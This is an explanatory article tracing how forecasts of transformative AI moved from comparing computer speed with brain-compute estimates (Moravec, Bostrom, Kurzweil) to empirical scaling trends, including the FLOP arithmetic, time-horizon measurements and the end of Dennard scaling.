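# How arguments for transformative AI shifted from hardware extrapolation to empirical scaling

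## What a forecast of transformative AI is made of

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. For decades, researchers have offered numerical arguments about when it might arrive. The older arguments compare the falling cost of computing with estimates of how much computing a human brain does. Since about 2017, the arguments have relied more on measurements of AI systems: how far their errors fall as developers put more computation into training them, how quickly training methods improve, and how long a task a system can finish. The old and new arguments use the same simple arithmetic, but they do not always forecast the same thing.

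### The target

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Roughly, AI is transformative if it sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of several ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or accounted for more than half of the world's wages. Or it could drive the transition itself, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

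Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this is. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something far smaller. The definition is also hard to apply. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found it far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) sets a numerical threshold, defining the term as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. That is easier to judge, but it still requires deciding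 which work is economically useful.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "human-level AI" refer to what a system can do, regardless of its effects. Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain and could be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which recounts this history, says the field still lacks clarity about how to measure general intelligence. Proposed definitions differ considerably. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They call this human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level AI", and score a model on ten equally weighted mental abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero on storing new long-term memories. In *Artificial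 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

A system could therefore be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is an AI that lacks many ordinary human abilities but reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as the industrial revolution did. AGI can also exist, at least for a time, without being transformative. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing, being deployed and transforming society, and years may pass between these stages.

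The choice of target can greatly change a forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone the paper calls high-level machine intelligence. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The form of the question also mattered. On the task question, the midpoint was 17 years away for respondents who named a year for a given probability and 34 years away for those who named a probability for a given year. An earlier survey had used "high-level machine intelligence" for a much lower bar, a machine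 that can carry out *most* human professions as well as a *typical* person.

The research group Epoch AI warned in its review of ten published forecasts that they use different definitions of the goal, so an average of them mixes slightly different predictions. But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

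### Counting computation

Most of the forecasts measure computation in FLOP. According to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026), one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers handle fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second, so it measures speed rather than the total amount of computation.

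Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model, that is, into adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) until it fits its data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how to work it out when a developer does not publish it. One method starts from the hardware. In 2020 OpenAI trained an image model, iGPT-L, for about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of peak speed, and Epoch AI assumes 30% here:

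2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The other method counts operations from the model's design. Passing one token (a word or part of a word) through a language model takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

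Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Inference takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so the same model needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Its training compute would be enough to run it for about 30 trillion tokens.

Training compute depends on both the budget and price-performance, which is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its November 2026 update, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023 and that the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI finds for leading language models since 2020. The periods do not match exactly, but larger budgets have evidently contributed more to the increase than cheaper chips have.

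Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, so lower is better. A language model has a high loss if it gave little probability to the words that came next. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so fivefold growth a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5. This coarse unit suits the data, because estimates of training compute are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% confidence ranges for them run from a factor of 3 either way, for well-documented models, to a factor of 31 for models such as GPT-4, whose developer disclosed little.

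### An input, a link and a threshold

Almost every numerical forecast of transformative AI combines an input that grows at a measured rate, an assumption that links the input to some ability, and a threshold at which the ability is reached. In the oldest version, the input is the speed of computers, and the threshold is an estimate of the brain's computing power, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's. The link is the assumption that a machine with as much computing power as a brain could soon be made to do what a brain does.

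*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent example of the same form. The researchers timed human experts on a set of software and research tasks, then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The input is the growth of this number, which doubled about every seven months for the leading models between 2019 and 2025. The threshold is one working month, or 167 hours, chosen partly because new employees often begin to justify their pay after about that long. The link is the assumption that success on the test tasks carries over to real work, where automatic scoring is rare and a worker has to deal with other people and changing conditions. If that assumption is false, the forecast date will be wrong even if the growth rate and threshold are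 correct.

With the link granted, the date follows from a short calculation. Suppose the input stands at level P and multiplies by g every year. After t years it stands at P × gᵗ. Set this equal to the threshold, solve for t, and the result is:

**years to threshold = log(threshold / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)**

The logarithms can be in any base, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same one. In base ten, the numerator is the remaining gap in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year.

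If a threshold is a million times above the present level, the gap is six orders of magnitude. An input that doubles every year gains 0.301 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in 6 / 0.301, or about 20 years. An input that grows tenfold a year closes it in 6 years. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the gap grows by one order of magnitude. This delays the crossing by 3.3 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate, regardless of the size of the original gap. The table adds two growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* to these round-number examples.

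| Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to close a millionfold gap | Change in the date from a tenfold error in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× (chip performance per dollar) | 0.17 | 35 | 5.8 years |
| 2× (round number) | 0.30 | 20 | 3.3 years |
| 5× (training compute of leading language models) | 0.70 | 8.6 | 1.4 years |
| 10× (round number) | 1.00 | 6 | 1 year |

### Why the growth rate can matter more than the threshold

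An error in the growth rate compounds every year, so it shifts the forecast date more the further away the threshold is, whereas an error in the threshold shifts the date by the same amount at any distance. If a forecaster expects growth of 2× a year and gets 1.81×, a millionfold gap takes a little over 23 years to close instead of 20, a delay about as long as a tenfold error in the threshold would cause. If growth is 10× instead of 2×, the forecast is wrong by 14 years. With growth at 2×, the threshold would have to be wrong by a factor of about 16,000 to produce the same error.

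METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives mid-2029 as its central date for AI reaching a one-month time horizon, with an 80% range about two years wide. It calculates that a tenfold error in the measured horizons would move that date by only about two years, since ten is 3.3 doublings at seven months each. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025, which improved faster, brings the date forward by about two and a half years. Kwa and colleagues are nonetheless more confident in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any single model. If the test set happens to contain easy tasks, every model looks better by a similar factor, and the slope doesn't change. They attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tests resemble real work, neither of which the 80% range includes.

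The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but growth rates change. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The higher rate would close a millionfold gap in under 8 years and the lower one in about 15. A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore has to split the gap into stages and add up the years. For example, growing tenfold a year for three years and then doubling every year would close the same gap in 13 years.

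The threshold still matters. If only one order of magnitude remains, a tenfold error in the threshold either doubles the wait or means that the threshold has already been passed. Some thresholds are uncertain by far more than a factor of ten. According to Epoch AI's summary of the "biological anchors" model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates of the training compute required run from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, compute would take 40 years to get from the bottom of that range to the top.

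Forecasters have kept this arithmetic and changed the input. They first used the density of transistors on a chip and the falling price of computing that came with it, then training compute, and then effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that efficiency improves roughly three- to fourfold a year. The growth factors multiply, so if compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The newest forecasts use measured performance on tasks as the input. They no longer have to assume that more computation will produce more ability, but they do assume that the tests resemble the work that would transform society.

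## 1950 to 2005: Matching computers to the brain

Alan Turing based the best-known early forecast of machine intelligence on computer memory. Turing (1950) described an "imitation game", in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

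Turing based his storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favored the lower values and thought most of the capacity was probably used for visual memories. The imitation game, he thought, would probably need no more than 10⁹ digits, about half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer of the day held about 165,000, so reaching 10⁹ in fifty years would require growth of only 19% a year. He was not worried about speed, because the computer parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

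Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace could fill the computer's memory in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. That seemed slow to him, so he suggested writing a simpler program that imitated a child's mind and then teaching it.

The founders of AI research also regarded programs as the bottleneck. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they wrote that the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of the machines they had. John McCarthy still thought so half a century later. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that, in his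 opinion, the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. He argued that if a program needs an enormous amount of computation to match a person, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. According to McCarthy, most AI researchers believed that the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

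Missing ideas have no measurable growth rate, so the formula for years to threshold gives no date. Anyone who wanted a date had to find a quantity that grew steadily.

### Moore's projection

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, described such a quantity without mentioning AI. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, but it also increases the share of defective chips, which eventually cancels the saving. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated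 from five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed much of the increase to denser packing, as the lines on a chip had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5.

"Moore's law" soon came to mean more than this. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which also made its own forecast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) pointed out that the term was ambiguous, since Moore had changed the doubling time to two years in 1975 and his original claim concerned the density of circuits, not their speed. Bostrom preferred to use the name for growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. AI forecasts need this version, but it is a different claim from Moore's, and forecasters projected it much further ahead. Moore had looked ten years ahead, and Bostrom thought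 the law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen, but some of the forecasts that relied on it looked ahead thirty years or more.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec had studied under McCarthy, but in the early 1970s he came to disagree with him about what human-level AI would require. Moravec was trying to make a computer see, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy's joke that human-level AI would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought it would take a much faster machine, and he tried to work out how fast.

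In his first estimate, in 1974, Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and concluded that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations a second. Computers in AI laboratories then did about 10⁶, or 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), and his colleagues found the estimate horribly pessimistic. Moravec disagreed because Intel had begun to sell a computer on a single chip, and he calculated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million such chips in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

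In the mid-1980s he started again from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists knew fairly well what the retina does, and roboticists had written programs that do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the finished version. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina appears to process about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

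100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or about 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second works out to only 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He agreed that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed instead that efficient programs could reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does without simulating each one. His estimate also covers only running the system, and he expected manufacturers to train it on machines perhaps 1,000 times more powerful.

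The step from retina to brain is the most doubtful. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) collects objections to the calculation, with Moravec's replies. In it, Anders Sandberg observed that the retina is flat, highly optimised and fairly uniform, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would give 1 to 10 million MIPS, which is lower than Moravec's figure, although Sandberg, in an apparent slip, wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small. In a separate calculation in *Brain limits*, Ralph Merkle scaled by neurons and arrived at 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

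Moravec had scaled by neurons himself in the 1980s and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and because he expected evolution to get the most computation out of a given amount of tissue, whether it built many small cells or a few large ones. He granted that the retina could make his estimate too high or too low. Evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computation into the retina, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. But the retina also has to be transparent, which may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain can use.

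For his own estimate, Sandberg divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor way to measure computation, because the same number of signals can produce very different amounts of useful work.

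Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and he took the closeness of the match as support for the estimate. This support is weak because nobody had measured how efficiently a grandmaster's brain plays chess, and if the estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of 1/300 would have seemed about as plausible. McCarthy drew a different lesson from Deep Blue, writing that chess programs do far more computation than a person does to make up for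 mechanisms their designers do not understand, and that better understanding would allow human-level play with much less.

Moravec also estimated the brain's computing power from its memory. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so this again gives 100 million MIPS. But he attributed that ratio to people configuring computers to respond at a human pace, so it is hardly independent evidence of how much computation a brain does.

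### From speed to a date

The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's threshold. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because a $20 million machine that did the work of one person made no economic sense. He therefore based his predicted date on when a "brain" would cost about $1,000. David Villa, another commentator, thought $20 million was a reasonable price for proof that human-level AI was possible, and added that a little more money might buy a machine that could improve itself. Moravec replied that the real cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars, and that few people expected the investment to pay off. He was content to wait until about 2020, since computing power grows exponentially with time but only in proportion to spending.

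According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a personal computer of 1997 did a little over 100 MIPS. Reaching the threshold, a million times higher, takes 20 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as it seemed to in the late 1990s, personal computers reach it around 2017. With the 18-month doubling time of the 1980s they reach it around 2027, and with the two-year doubling time of earlier decades around 2037. Moravec expected them to reach it in the 2020s.

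Moravec's earlier forecast was for 10¹³ operations a second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. Between the two forecasts he raised the threshold tenfold and cut the price tenfold, so a dollar had to buy a hundred times more computation. At an 18-month doubling time, that should have added ten years. The date barely moved because, he explained, data from the 1990s showed that the cost of computing had begun to fall faster, which happened to offset the stricter requirement.

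### Other forecasts from the same trend

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on the hardware trend without committing to an estimate of the brain's computing power. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described a 1992 workshop, held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, where participants disagreed widely about how far computers were from matching the brain. Most accepted Moravec's earlier estimate that hardware would match it in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally believed, in which case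 computers might be ten orders of magnitude short. At one doubling every 18 months, the difference between these two minority estimates is 35 years. Vinge thought that if the larger one was right, the event he predicted might never happen.

Bostrom estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower figure was Moravec's. Bostrom calculated the upper one by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹². Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 or 18 months, he expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such machines. His dates look much earlier than Moravec's mainly because he was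 forecasting supercomputers that cost tens of millions of dollars, while Moravec was forecasting machines that cost $1,000.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also used a $1,000 machine as his benchmark. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second, or 200 for each of 100 trillion connections between neurons. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, and repeated the forecast in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives 10¹⁹ for a simulation of the important details of every neuron and connection. It also forecasts that a $1,000 machine will reach the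 lower figure around 2023.

As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument, Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, is roughly when each year's new computers would have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second and the world would be spending about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then do at least 10²⁶ calculations a second, which was his estimate for all human brains together.

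| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, a few billion dollars | About ten years away |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Vinge, 1993 | None of his own | Not specified | 2005 to 2030, for superhuman intelligence |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
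| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 to 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | About 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | About 2023 |

### Why the argument persuaded people

Computing power per dollar had been growing for longer than most trends in technology last. Moravec plotted it for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. It rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, when calculators were mechanical or electromechanical, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines had much the same shape. Growth had continued as engineers replaced gears with relays, relays with vacuum tubes, tubes with transistors and single transistors with integrated circuits. Forecasts of its end had a poor record. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chips with details 3 micrometres across were close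 to the limit, but progress then sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996. Moravec answered that laboratories already had replacement technologies waiting, as they had twenty years before.

Disagreement about the brain's computing power did little to weaken the case. Bostrom calculated that another factor of ten would add only three to five years to his upper date. He later wrote in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that the exact numbers hardly mattered, since computers would almost certainly reach human-level computing power well before 2050.

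Moravec and Kurzweil both thought that the growth rate was rising. Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

**S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00)**

The year appears in an exponent of an exponent, so the growth rate grows exponentially. The formula implies growth of about 1.8 times a year in 2000 and about 2.1 times in 2023. If growth stayed at its 2000 rate, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of one human brain in 2026 instead of 2023, a small difference. But it would not buy the equivalent of all human brains until the mid-2060s, whereas *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 2049.

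Proponents of the hardware argument also used it to explain AI's disappointing history. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but according to Moravec the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's brain. Spending on each machine had fallen as fast as the price of computing. AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Once the move to cheaper machines no longer offset the improvement in hardware, the power available to AI programs began to double every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Bostrom accepted this account and concluded that past failures were no argument against future success, because the shortage of computing power that had caused them was over.

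### Whether ability follows hardware

All of these dates depend on the assumption that AI improves as computers get faster. Moravec's evidence for this came mostly from thirty years of machine vision. At 1 MIPS, programs could track a white line or a white spot. At 10 MIPS they could follow complex grey patches well enough to guide cruise missiles, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. Similarly, programs that read most printed type appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after they reached 100. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 for finding objects in clutter. He acknowledged that he had no data beyond that.

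So the tasks that computers had mastered in real time, most of them involving perception, lay at or below a millionth of Moravec's threshold for the whole brain. Faster hardware was only one of the changes. The Sphinx II speech recogniser of 1992 had more computing power than earlier systems, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. Chess provides a longer record, because computer companies lent their best machines to chess projects even while the rest of AI was stuck at 1 MIPS. Between the 1950s and 1997, chess programs went from playing atrociously to beating the world champion. Moravec credited this to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine, along with a handful of good ideas and better-tuned ways of scoring positions.

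In the published commentary, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, Hanson argued, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest computer any AI researcher could use, Moravec had to show how fast that had been between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed that some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

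Moravec replied that such machines had been less useful than they looked. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He also argued that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would have made each of them a hundred times more powerful, an advantage of about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that even with that cut, progress would have been faster by Moravec's logic.

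Moravec then described a simple model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation that starts at 100 MIPS. The price of computing halves every year, and full human performance takes 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, the workstations reach human performance in year 20. If the funder dismisses half the researchers and gives the rest twice the computing power, the date moves to year 19. It moves to year 17 with 125 researchers, and to year 14 with ten, each using a $10 million supercomputer. But the smaller teams would still have to make all the discoveries that 1,000 people would have made in 20 years, and Moravec did not believe that ten people could. He wrote that AI needed a great deal of trial and error and some luck.

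This made researchers' experiments an input alongside computing power, but Hanson pointed out that the model had no formula for how the number of researchers and the speed of their machines determine the rate of successful trials. Without one, the model led to the absurd conclusion that, if adding researchers never reduced their efficiency, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

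Hanson also doubted that the examples were representative. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they believed that computing power limited progress there. They worked instead on problems that they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would do little for those problems. Moravec thought the pioneers of AI had made a "giant mistake" by imitating only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that intuition needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether anyone could gather that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as when a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he still thought computing power set the pace of progress under the circumstances of the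 time. His forecast made the stronger assumption that it would continue to do so through another millionfold increase.

Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second. Little had come of it. Speed was necessary, he wrote, but an intelligent machine also needed the right structure. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, though its brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a human's, and that AI researchers had been working with computers about a hundred million times too weak.

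The other forecasters did not expect software to arrive automatically either. Vinge thought writing it would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil expected the software in 2029, later than the hardware, and thought researchers would get it by scanning and copying the brain. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that his software forecast was more controversial. Bostrom estimated that neuroscience would reveal enough about how the brain learns by about 2012, but he called this "a wild guess", and no measured trend supported either his date or Kurzweil's.

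In an October 2005 postscript to his paper, Bostrom noted that the fastest supercomputer had passed 10¹⁴ operations a second, and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In another postscript, in March 2008, he explained that he had meant only to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought this less than 50% likely.

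## 2005 to 2012: Doubts that hardware was enough

By the time Bostrom wrote his 2005 postscript, the processors in ordinary computers had almost stopped getting faster. The forecasts of the 1990s had treated smaller transistors, faster processors and cheaper computing as one trend, called Moore's law. In the mid-2000s the three diverged, and anyone who forecast AI from hardware had to say which of them mattered. A more basic doubt was whether hardware was enough, since some supercomputers had already reached the lower estimates of the brain's computing power and nobody knew what program to run on them.

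### The end of Dennard scaling

In the 1970s the IBM engineer Robert Dennard described how to make transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter. The power a transistor uses when it switches depends on three quantities:

**power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency**

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30% and lower its voltage by 30%, which keeps the electric field inside it constant. Its capacitance, the charge it has to move for each volt, also falls by 30%, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its earlier value. Its area also halves, so the power per square millimetre does not change. A chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors and run them 1.4 times as fast on the same power.

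This works only while the voltage keeps falling. According to the blog Shape of Code, engineers had difficulty going below about 1 volt, and one of the transistor's insulating layers leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses about as much power after a 30% shrink as before (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1). A chip with twice as many transistors then uses twice the power, and the next generation doubles it again. According to a blog post by the chip-design company Cadence, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, pointed out that chips would get as hot as the sun.

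Chip makers kept shrinking transistors but stopped raising the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Intel's chips reached 2 billion cycles per second in 2001. KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall* says clock speeds visibly flattened in 2003, and Shape of Code says they finally stopped rising in 2007. Moravec had dismissed warnings from 1996 that electronics had perhaps another decade of progress left, but they were about right for clock speed.

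Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. More processors help only if a program can divide its work among them, the difficulty Moravec had met with the Connection Machine. Graphics chips, or GPUs, already worked in parallel because they had to draw many parts of an image at once. In 2006 Nvidia replaced the specialised units in its GPUs with a uniform set of processors that could do a wider range of calculations, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Such chips suit neural networks, which mostly multiply matrices, because a GPU can calculate many entries of the result at the same time.

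These gains took more money and electricity than the earlier ones had. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked each year's best Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2007 to 2025. Its speed at the arithmetic that AI uses most grew by 69% a year, slightly slower than desktop processors had improved in the late 1990s. But its launch price rose by 23% a year, and its rated power rose from 171 to 1,100 watts.

### Price-performance after 2005

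In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil argued that Moore's law was only the fifth "paradigm" in a fall in computing costs that began with the US census of 1890. On this view, he was not refuted when clock speeds stopped rising, because the trend that matters is price-performance, which engineers can sustain by other means when one method runs out.

Price-performance did keep growing, but more slowly than the yearly doubling that Moravec had reported for the late 1990s. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. Other estimates vary with the hardware and the type of arithmetic:

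| Hardware | Measure | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, estimated by Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008 | Instructions per second | 1.7 years |
| Ordinary processors, same estimate | FLOP/s | 2.3 years |
| GPUs, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.0 years |
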